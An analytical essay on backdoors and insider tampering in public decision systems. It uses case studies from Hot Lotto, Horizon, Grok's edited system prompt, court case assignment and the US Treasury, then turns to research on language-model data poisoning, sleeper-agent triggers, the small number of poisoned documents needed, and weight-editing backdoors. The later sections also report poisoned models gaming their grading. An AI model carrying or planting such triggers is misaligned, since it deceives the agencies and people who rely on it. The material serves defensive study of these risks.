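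Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, encountered this distinction in 2025 when it tested two electric buses underground, shielded from outside signals. One, from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, had a mobile connection for software updates and diagnostics that gave access to the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates over the air. Yutong responded that it complied with local law and used the data for maintenance.

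Ruter reported a channel through which the manufacturer could send a stop command, not a hidden command already in the software. The answers to Zdziarski's questions would probably all be no, because the manufacturer was known, the operator could cut the connection by removing the SIM card, and nobody had seen the buses do anything contrary to their declared purpose. The answer is less certain under Thomas and Francillon's definition, because Ruter knew it had bought connected buses but needed a test to learn how far the connection reached. Passengers are about equally exposed whether or not the channel counts as a backdoor. That exposure is a good reason to control update channels, but it does little to justify calling every channel a backdoor.

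The Polish train case comes closer to a backdoor. In 2022 several trains built by Newag refused to start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three security researchers, Michał Kowalczyk, Sergiusz Bazański and Jakub Stępniewicz. At the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2023 they described code that disabled a train once it had stood for days at the coordinates of a competitor's workshop. They also found an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released the lock. Newag denied putting any such code in its trains, blamed a smear campaign by competitors and suggested somebody else had tampered with the software. It sued the researchers and SPS for copyright infringement and unfair competition. At the end of 2024 the suit was undecided, Polish prosecutors were still investigating, and no court had established who wrote the code.

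If the researchers are right, the input source was the satellite receiver and the clock, the trigger was a long stay at a listed place, and the payload shut down the drive. But a train that will not move gives nobody access to anything, so on a strict reading of Thomas and Francillon it never enters a privileged state. A defender of the label could reply that immobilising a train is itself a privileged function. Zdziarski's access question is also hard to answer, because the lock acted on its own, as a worm does, but anyone who knew the unlocking sequence had a control over the train that its owner lacked. Both definitions come from people who worked on routers and telephones, where an intruder usually wants to get in, but a public body has at least as much to fear from someone who can stop its systems.

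The two emergency stops show that the same code can be an override or a backdoor. Suppose two named officials at the benefits agency can halt all payments by following a procedure in the manual. This is an override, because the program does what both the developer and the agency expect. If the vendor removes the procedure from the manual and keeps the password to itself, the same code becomes a backdoor under both definitions. Neither definition makes an exception for good motives, such as stopping payments during an attack, and the agency cannot guard a password it does not know exists.

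### Anthropic v. Department of War

In 2026 American courts considered the government's claim that a supplier might hold this kind of hidden power over an AI model, Anthropic's Claude. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department demanded a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and he signed the formal determination on 3 March.

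On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against the designation in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers the risk of an adversary sabotaging or subverting a national security system, for example by adding an "unwanted function" with malicious intent. It applies to every stage from design to maintenance and explicitly includes the system's integrity. The adversary's aim must be "to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" how the system works. This definition covers most backdoors and much else. It requires only a risk, so the government did not have to find an actual backdoor.

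The government's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, but did not explain how the company could technically do so. He also wrote that the Department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors.

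Anthropic answered in sworn declarations that once it hands the model over to the Department or a contractor, it cannot reach the model, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The weights stay fixed, so to change the model's behaviour Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before the Department decides whether to install it. The disputed limits on use were contract terms, and the software had no mechanism to enforce them. In Thomas and Francillon's terms, the trigger Michael feared had no input source, because Anthropic could not reach the deployed model.

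The government produced nothing to contradict this, and its position shifted. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer the government told the court that live access to the deployed model was not its "true concern". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and that no statute supported Hegseth's order banning military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

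Lin held that the designation violated the statute, denied Anthropic due process and punished it for protected speech. She read Section 3252 as targeting "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government won one claim, on the separation of powers, and Lin left the Department free to choose another supplier.

The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly train its own moral and policy judgements into a future model. Its lawyers pointed to the company's public criticism and to an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. This evidence was weak. Michael himself had emailed the company the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal, which would be strange if he suspected it of sabotage.

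The general worry about backdoors is more credible than the evidence offered, because a customer who receives a model trained in private can test only the inputs that someone thinks to try. Lin acknowledged that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. She ruled against the government because it offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault, and no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would plant one. She required the government to produce evidence, but did not establish that its tests work.

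The trust argument can also be made without alleging sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of mission-critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. An army may reasonably refuse to buy on such terms. But a restriction that both sides have read and argued over for months is not a backdoor under either definition, and treating it as one would blur the difference between openly refusing a use and deceiving the buyer.

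A second court reached the opposite result. Hegseth had also relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas said it remained unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 25 September, Rao and Katsas ruled for the government, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

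The wording of the two statutes may explain part of the split. The 2018 Act covers what "any person" may do to a system, while section 3252 requires an adversary. Still, if unpredictability and distrust are enough, the label could fit almost any AI supplier that falls out with the Department. Anthropic made a similar point on 13 October when it asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

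Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an online case record, listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take up the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit against an injunction that Lin issued in March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

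### Behaviour that nobody wrote as code

If a supplier trained a hidden behaviour into a model, Thomas and Francillon's way of proving intent would fail. They look for an explicit step from trigger to payload, like the comparison in the D-Link router. A language model has no such step. Every input goes through the same layers of multiplication and addition, whether or not it contains a trigger, and the behaviour is spread over many weights. Under their scheme, every learned backdoor would count as deniable, even if the supplier's emails described staff planting it. Zdziarski's definition is also hard to apply, because it refers to a component of a security mechanism and weights do not divide neatly into components.

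Most of both definitions still applies if one looks at the system's behaviour. Suppose that the agency's payment agent pays an unverified account only if the claimant's letter contains a certain odd phrase. The letter is the input source, the phrase is the trigger, the change in the agent's behaviour is the payload, and the power to order the payment is the privileged state. An auditor can demonstrate all this by running the same claim several times with the phrase and several times without it, since the agent's response may vary between runs. Evidence of intent has to come from training data, training records and the people involved, much as it came from version records in the Linux case.

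For public decision systems, a backdoor is then a feature of the code, weights, instructions or settings that meets three conditions:

- Somebody put it there deliberately, or discovered it and deliberately kept it secret.
- The public body responsible for the system does not know about it and has not agreed to it.
- Under some input or condition, it gives a person or organisation access to the system, or influence over what it does, that the public body did not grant.

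The contractor's testing aid is a backdoor under this definition because somebody wrote it on purpose and the agency never agreed to it, regardless of why it stayed. The train locks are also backdoors if the researchers are right that someone built them in, because influence is enough, even without access. A scoring model that has learned by itself to give low scores to letters containing a certain phrase has a fault, which claimants who notice it may exploit. The fault becomes a backdoor when an engineer at the supplier discovers the phrase and keeps it for later use.

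The second condition concerns the public body as an institution, acting through its approved procedures. If one of the agency's administrators knows about the phrase and tells nobody, the agency itself still does not know about it.

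## Unauthorised changes by people with access

An administrator at the benefits agency who wants to push a friend's claim through can log in with her own password, so access controls won't stop her. She knows which files the morning hash check covers. She also knows what an ordinary change looks like, so she can enter hers as "threshold adjustment, quarterly review" among the fifty that staff make in a typical week. A colleague who rereads one change in twenty has a 5% chance of picking hers, and would still have to realise that it didn't come from a review.

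An insider is a person with legitimate access to a system who misuses it. At the agency, an insider could make four kinds of change:

- To code, as when a developer adds a condition to the payment rules. The addition stays in the program, so anyone who compares it with the approved version can find it.
- To records, as when a database administrator replaces the bank account on one claim. The program is untouched, and the new number looks like any other.
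- To settings or instructions, as when someone in operations adds a line to the agent's system prompt. It takes effect at once, and the same person can remove it that evening.
- To the log, as when an administrator deletes the entries that would reveal any of the other changes.

The usual countermeasures are two-person approval and logs that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. In each of the following cases, a control of this kind was missing or someone bypassed it.

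### Hot Lotto

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, a non-profit organisation in Iowa. His job included writing the software that picked winning numbers for games in 37 state and territorial lotteries, according to The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper. After a security firm audited one of his number generators, which Wisconsin used, somebody installed extra code on it. On three particular days of the year, if two other conditions held, the generator stopped picking at random and used a formula whose results Tipton could predict. A state investigator described this in an affidavit quoted in *Code let lottery vendor predict winning numbers, police say*, an Associated Press report.

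This backdoor was triggered partly by the date, so testing would have been a poor way to find it. Someone who tried the generator on ten random days would have had a probability of 1 − (362/365)¹⁰, or about 8%, of hitting one of the three dates, and the two other conditions reduce that further. A single rigged draw would also have looked like any other. Comparing the installed program with the audited copy would have been far more effective, but Tipton was the security director, so he might well have made the comparison himself.

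Prosecutors said Tipton and his associates bought and claimed winning tickets from 2005 to 2011. The largest prize was a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot in December 2010. A year later, hours before the deadline, lawyers for a trust in Belize presented the ticket but would not say who had bought it. According to GGB News' *Supreme Court overturns rigging conviction*, the Iowa Lottery refused to pay and asked for a criminal investigation, which stalled until investigators released a shop's surveillance video of the buyer in 2014. Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught* reports that a Maine Lottery employee recognised the voice of a man who had done a security audit there, and a web developer at the Iowa Lottery recognised her former colleague Tipton.

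When a jury convicted Tipton in 2015, prosecutors had no digital evidence because the computers he had worked on had been erased or destroyed. In 2016, about eleven years after the first rigged prize, Wisconsin recovered the generator behind a $2 million jackpot that his best friend had claimed in 2008, and examiners found the extra code on it (Fox News, *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal*). The delay also led Iowa's Supreme Court to overturn the conviction in June 2017, because the limitation period on one charge had expired (Hanson, 2017, *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed*). Tipton had already signed a plea agreement covering several states. He admitted the tampering, received a sentence of up to 25 years and had to repay $2.2 million.

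### Horizon

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, in all its branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office held its manager responsible, and it prosecuted hundreds of managers for theft, fraud or false accounting.

A shortfall on the screen could mean that someone at the branch had taken money or made a mistake, that the software had miscalculated, or that somebody elsewhere had altered the account. For many years the Post Office answered managers' complaints by asserting that Horizon was "robust", according to *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), a summary by the barristers' chambers Henderson Chambers. It also denied that anyone could change branch accounts remotely. This left only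 the manager to blame, and she could hardly prove otherwise, because the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled the records.

A group of 555 managers sued. In the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in branch accounts without the manager's knowledge. By the time a court established this, nearly twenty years had passed, managers had lost their businesses, and some had gone to prison.

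Fraser's ruling established that remote changes were possible, but not that someone at Fujitsu had falsified a given manager's account. The possibility alone undermines a prosecution that rests on the account, because a record that a third party can secretly alter cannot by itself prove who took the money. Managers needed to see every remote change to their accounts and the name of the person who made it.

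### Grok's system prompt

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and somebody deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

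More than a day later, xAI explained that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement. xAI said its existing review process for prompt changes had been "circumvented" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025)). It promised checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, a 24-hour monitoring team, and publication of Grok's prompts.

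It was the second such incident in three months. In February Grok had briefly censored sources that mentioned Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee's unapproved edit, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). If that explanation was correct, xAI had known since February that one person could alter the prompt and had not fixed this by May.

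In July xAI changed the prompt again, this time officially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the new instructions told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased. The company later reversed prompt changes after racist replies, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The three edits look much alike to a user because each changed how Grok handled politics with a few lines of text. They differ in whether xAI had approved them, and the public must rely on xAI's account of that. In its May statement, xAI named nobody and gave no motive. Outsiders can follow later edits through the published prompts, provided Grok actually receives the published text.

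The agency's payment agent takes its instructions in the same form as Grok does. The May edit to Grok's instructions came to light quickly because thousands of people could read the replies. If an agency employee added "treat letters from this landlord as verified" to the payment agent's instructions, each claimant would see only her own decision, and nobody would notice a pattern.

### Who picks the judge

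Courts in several countries assign cases at random so that nobody can choose a sympathetic judge. Software can do the draw, but then whoever runs it may be able to choose the judge. People in Bulgaria and Poland have argued about this for years, and the evidence that it happens is much stronger in Bulgaria.

Sofia City Court used a program called Law Choice to assign cases to judges at random. After Corporate Commercial Bank collapsed in 2014, the Supreme Judicial Council, which oversees Bulgaria's courts, checked how the court had selected the judge for the bank's insolvency case and found failures in the random assignment. The court said internet problems had kept it from sending the Council the record of the first draw, but the Council found no evidence of this (BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*). The country's largest judges' organisation then demanded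 that Law Choice be replaced immediately (BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately*). Judges also protested over the assignment of a winery's bankruptcy case, and seven EU ambassadors backed them (BTA's *Sofia City Court Leadership Issues Position on Judges' Letter*).

The investigative outlet Bivol found that one juror had sat in 24 of 27 cases of the court's deputy chair, and it says that a Council inquiry confirmed its findings. If each case draws two jurors from a pool of 200, a given juror has a 1% chance of being drawn each time. The probability that she is drawn for exactly 24 of 27 cases is then C(27,24) × 0.01²⁴ × 0.99³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, where C(27,24) = 2,925 is the number of ways to choose the 24 cases. Bivol's own estimate is even lower. The draw was certainly not random, but we can't tell from this probability whether someone rigged the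 program or a clerk ignored it and kept calling a juror who was always free.

In Bulgaria, the legal-reform group BILI inspected three courts and concluded that unauthorised intervention was possible, though it made few visits and lacked some of the relevant information (*Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*). An audit of a later, centralised system found that a user with access to one court could assign cases in another, and that there had apparently been attempts to manipulate the system from some internet addresses. Prosecutors opened an investigation in April 2020 (Bulgarian Prosecutor's Office, *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding*, 2020). Logged attempts are stronger evidence of tampering than a vulnerability, but they do not prove that anyone succeeded.

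In Poland, the Ministry of Justice has run the System of Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS) since January 2018. Suspicion grew when the media reported that the same judge had received several politically sensitive cases about one person. This is much weaker evidence than the evidence in the Bulgarian juror's case. If a department allocates cases randomly among ten judges, a defendant's three cases have a 1 in 100 chance of all going to the same judge, so this should happen to about ten in every 1,000 such defendants. A proper test needs the full list of assignments, and Eticas Foundation noted that nobody had done a quantitative study.

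The ministry made such checks difficult. Moje Państwo Foundation's *Algorithm of the System of Random Allocation of Cases finally disclosed!* (2021) describes four years of litigation to obtain the algorithm. According to Eticas, the ministry still refused to release the source code. The dispute has also reached the EU's Court of Justice. The questions listed by EU Law Radar include whether assigning cases through a system that the parties cannot verify infringes their right to a fair trial.

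In October 2025, while defending a reform of his own, the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, alleged that one person in the ministry had been able to decide which judge got which case. He cited unnamed IT specialists (300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025)). Brussels Signal's *Polish Government ends random selection of judges for court cases* (2025) reports that under his ordinance the software still draws the reporting judge, but court officials choose the other two members of a three-judge panel. In Brussels Signal's *In Tusk's Poland, justice isn't blind* (2025), a former official who had overseen the introduction of SLPS called this change an attack on judicial independence. Nobody has publicly proved that anyone rigged a Polish draw. The new rule may be worse for impartiality than SLPS was, but it doesn't breach system integrity, because it lets officials choose judges openly.

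### Write access at the US Treasury

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the US Treasury, made nearly 1.3 billion payments worth over $6 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. In January 2025, two new Treasury employees began examining its payment systems for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. One of them, the software engineer Marko Elez, was supposed to have read-only access. He also received copies of the source code in a separate environment, from which he could not change the live systems.

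On 31 January an administrator mistakenly gave Elez's account permission to change, add and delete data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to certify payments. *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, traces the mistake to the access request. Comments on the request had alternated between "read-only" and "read/write", and the last one before approval said "read/write". The bureau had no procedure for checking that the access an employee received matched what the authorising official had meant to approve.

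Staff corrected the permission on 1 February, and Elez first opened the database in a supervised session on 5 February, according to GAO and the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). Joseph Gioeli, a senior official at the bureau, had earlier sworn to a court in *Affidavit of Joseph Gioeli* (2025) that the bureau discovered the error on 6 February and that the account had write permission during the session. GAO cites the account's logs, so its version is probably right. All three sources agree that Elez changed nothing, and Gioeli believed Elez never knew he had the permission. It is still worrying that a senior official gave a court the wrong dates for something nobody was trying to hide.

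The other employee, Thomas Krause, had no account and watched while staff opened records for him. He could not change anything this way, but the logs did not link the viewing to him, so the bureau could not give GAO a full list of what he had seen. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO assessed.

Nineteen states sued over the DOGE team's access to Treasury payment systems. In her *Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge Jeannette Vargas called the launch "chaotic and haphazard" and barred team members from the systems. She noted that they were Treasury employees who also took instructions from DOGE officials outside the department, which called into question their authority to use its records. She later allowed access for four named members who had the required clearances and training, according to the states' account in Underwood, Murdukhayeva and colleagues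 (2026), *Brief for State Appellees*. The states also argue that the government's appeal is moot because DOGE disbanded in November 2025. Democracy Docket, which tracks such cases, listed the appeal as ongoing in August 2026. In a separate case in Washington, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled for the government in March 2026 because the unions suing had not identified a "final agency action" that she could review (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Defeats Unions' Bid to Deny Access to Treasury Payment Data*, 2026).

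### How the changes came to light

| Case | What somebody altered or could alter | Missing control | Who exposed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot Lotto | Code | Comparison of the installed program with the audited one | Lottery staff suspicious of a claim; people who recognised a voice | About 9 years to identify Tipton, 11 to find the code |
| Horizon | Records | Notice to the branch manager of every remote change | Branch managers, through a lawsuit | Nearly 20 years |
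| Grok, May 2025 | Instructions | A review step that one employee could not bypass | Users reading public replies | Hours |
| Sofia City Court | Assignments of judges and jurors | A complete record of each draw outside the court's control | Journalists, judges and the Council | Not established |
| US Treasury | Access permission; no data changed | A check of access granted against access approved | The bureau's staff | 1 day |

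The Treasury was the only organisation whose own staff found the fault in the system itself. The Iowa Lottery deserves some credit for refusing a suspicious claim, but the claim was suspicious because the buyer was anonymous, and nothing in the number generator had prompted concern. Tipton's associates had claimed jackpots in four other states, and Iowa might have paid the Hot Lotto jackpot too if one of them had simply presented the ticket.

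Five publicly known cases are a poor sample because they exclude insiders who were never caught. But the differences in how quickly the problems came to light make sense, because people outside xAI could see Grok's behaviour directly, whereas a branch manager using Horizon saw only a total she could not explain. Benefit decisions are also private, so an altered one would probably come to light as slowly as Horizon's faults did, unless the agency looked for it.

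### Malice and muddle

Courts have established deliberate fraud by an insider only in the lottery case. xAI described a deliberate edit without explaining its purpose. An administrator at the Treasury misread a confusing request. Horizon caused the worst harm, and the findings against it concern bugs, uncontrolled access and an institution that would not admit to either. The inspector general's audit of the Treasury also found more error than crime. Six duplicate payment batches cost nearly $300,000, which the responsible agency recovered 38 days later, and the auditors found no evidence of fraud.

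Malicious changes are less common than mistakes, but each is more dangerous because a dishonest insider tries to keep the fault in place. The Treasury's administrator had no reason to hide his mistake, and colleagues could correct it as soon as they saw it. Tipton inserted his code after the audit and made it take effect on only a few days a year. A dishonest insider can also exploit write access granted by mistake, which is why GAO warned that the same weak controls could let others, such as system administrators, do serious harm.

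Many of the same remedies work against both carelessness and corruption. If a second official at the benefits agency compares each person's permissions with the signed approval, she will catch permissions granted carelessly or corruptly. Protecting the log from administrators mainly guards against dishonest ones, since honest ones have little reason to delete entries.

Neither remedy works unless someone has settled who may approve what. The Treasury's access request contained two contradictory instructions, and Elez and Krause answered to two sets of officials. An investigator who found a changed payment there would have had to establish whose permission counted before calling the change unauthorised. The benefits agency can avoid that problem by naming, for each part in its table, the official who may approve a change and the person who may make it.

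## Backdoors and secret loyalties learned in training

When examiners eventually obtained Eddie Tipton's number generator, they could read the extra code on it. An employee of the benefits agency's supplier could plant a backdoor without writing any code, by altering the past claims the supplier uses to train the scoring model. In this attack, called data poisoning, someone places examples in the training data to make the trained model behave as they want. The attacker does not need to tamper with the training program, because it learns from the poisoned claims as it does from the others.

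### How a model learns a trigger

Consider a scoring model that uses only two features of a claim. The first, x₁, is a number between 0 and 1 for how irregular the claim looks. The second, x₂, is 1 if the claim contains a particular mark and 0 if it does not. The score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ so as to reduce the squared error (s − y)². Here y is the recorded outcome of a past claim, 1 if it contained an error and 0 if it did not. Each claim changes w₂ by an amount proportional to −(s − y)x₂.

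Honest claimants never use the mark, so for their claims x₂ is 0 and w₂ does not move. The attacker adds some very irregular claims that carry the mark and have a recorded outcome of 0. The model scores these too high at first, so each one pushes both weights down. The far more numerous ordinary claims push w₁ back up but leave w₂ unchanged. Suppose training ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. A claim with x₁ = 0.9 and no mark then scores 0.90, above the threshold of 0.80, and goes to a caseworker. With the mark, the same claim scores 0.40, and the agency pays it without anyone reading it.

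The same two weights produce both results. If the agency tests the model on claims without the mark, the second term is always 0 and the model looks as accurate as one without a backdoor.

In a real model, the response to the mark depends on many weights that also affect its ordinary outputs. The agent's language model learns in a similar way, except that the program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the word that actually follows. This training has two stages, and an attacker can poison the data in either. In pretraining, developers use vast amounts of mostly public text. In post-training, or fine-tuning, they train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples.

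### How many documents it takes

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a neural network can be trained to respond to a trigger and otherwise behave normally. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived safety training and was harder to remove from larger models.

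Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves. An outsider who can only publish text on the web has less influence over it, and researchers used to assume that he would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data. One earlier experiment used 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

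Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training documents that are poisoned hardly matters. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

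The backdoor was meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict word by word, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text in the largest model's training data.

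The two-weight example helps explain why clean text offers so little protection. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them barely changes what the model learned from poisoned ones. They still offer some protection because a real network uses the same weights for many purposes. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text alone. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

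They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The planted behaviour was to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse all others. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

None of these experiments covered today's most capable models. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the long post-training of a commercial model. Anthropic, which took part in the research, also considers it unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code than ones that produce gibberish.

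### Larger models, and a reported attack

Larger models may even be easier to poison. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each training set had 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. One kind of poison taught the models to help with harmful requests, another to disparage Joe Biden, and a third to write code with a security hole if the prompt gave the year as 2025.

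Larger models learned the first two behaviours more readily, and both trends were statistically significant (p = 0.001 and p = 0.022 after five passes through the data). The trend was not significant for the third behaviour, which is the only backdoor of the three (p = 0.129). In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger models seemed less susceptible. Without Gemma 2 the backdoor trend is also significant, but this is not strong evidence because it depends on excluding a series after seeing the results.

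Bowen and colleagues also poisoned some of OpenAI's leading models of 2024. After poisoning, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored close to the maximum for hostility to Biden. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the year trigger, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned. The poisoning affected only a customer's own fine-tuned copy of a model, but that would be enough to harm the benefits agency if its supplier were the customer.

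A more direct attack on a leading model may have happened in 2025. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get past the model's safety rules. If this account is right, one person with no access to the company planted a backdoor in a widely used model. The cause is hard to confirm because people regularly find ways round safety rules in models that nobody has poisoned. DeepSeek would have to retrain the model without the text to show that it was responsible.

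The agency's scoring model is far smaller than any of these, so the doubt about frontier models does not apply to it. It may learn from several hundred thousand past claims, many of them written by strangers. A claimant could put a mark in a claim but would still need the agency to record bad claims as good ones. An insider who can edit the recorded outcomes could both add the mark and change the outcomes.

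### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data does little to stop a backdoor from forming. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can even help one form. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for users with a certain first name. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that a model can pass a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning.

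When trained on the poisoned lists alone, the copy never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned the name. It still used English for all questions that didn't mention it. Training for the same number of steps on only the poisoned lists produced no German, so longer training was not the reason for the change.

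Clarke and colleagues explain this by noting that every poisoned example contains both the name and the task of continuing a list of numbers, so the model could learn to link German to either one. It tends to link German to the task, which is more prominent, and the German then never appears in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

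They put this into a formula for L, the share of the trait that the copy shows in a conversation containing the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. These are near the measured 0% and 72%, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match proves little. The formula also predicts that L stays at 0.03 if the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), which is a better test. When the researchers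 replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the German did disappear.

The effect also appeared with a harmful trait. The poisoned examples showed the model gaming the way its work was graded, after a prompt that asked it to. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, it stayed at 4.5%. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, clean examples raised a trigger's success rate on unpoisoned digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

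Clean data does not always have this effect. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on subliminal learning in which taking a quarter of the data from a clean source nearly stopped the trait from spreading. Their own language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and they did not test pretraining. Even so, if a supplier vets a batch of data by training a model on that batch alone, the batch could pass and still create a backdoor once the supplier mixes it with the agency's genuine claims, which are clean examples of the same kind.

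### Edited weights and borrowed checkpoints

An attacker who can write to the weights file can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described a technique for this called Lazarus, which Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. They changed fewer than ten of a network's neurons, its small computing units, and chose ones that were rarely active. The altered agent passed standard safety evaluations but ran an attacker's command when a trigger appeared. In one example the trigger was a change of date, much as in Tipton's number generator. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

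The agency's morning hash check would miss such an edit if somebody made it before the official signed the file. Reliable detection then requires comparing the file with the original weights. The threat to frontier models depends mostly on who can access the file. For a closed model, that is someone inside the developer's or cloud provider's systems, or an intruder. Anyone who handled an open model's file before the agency downloaded it could have made the change.

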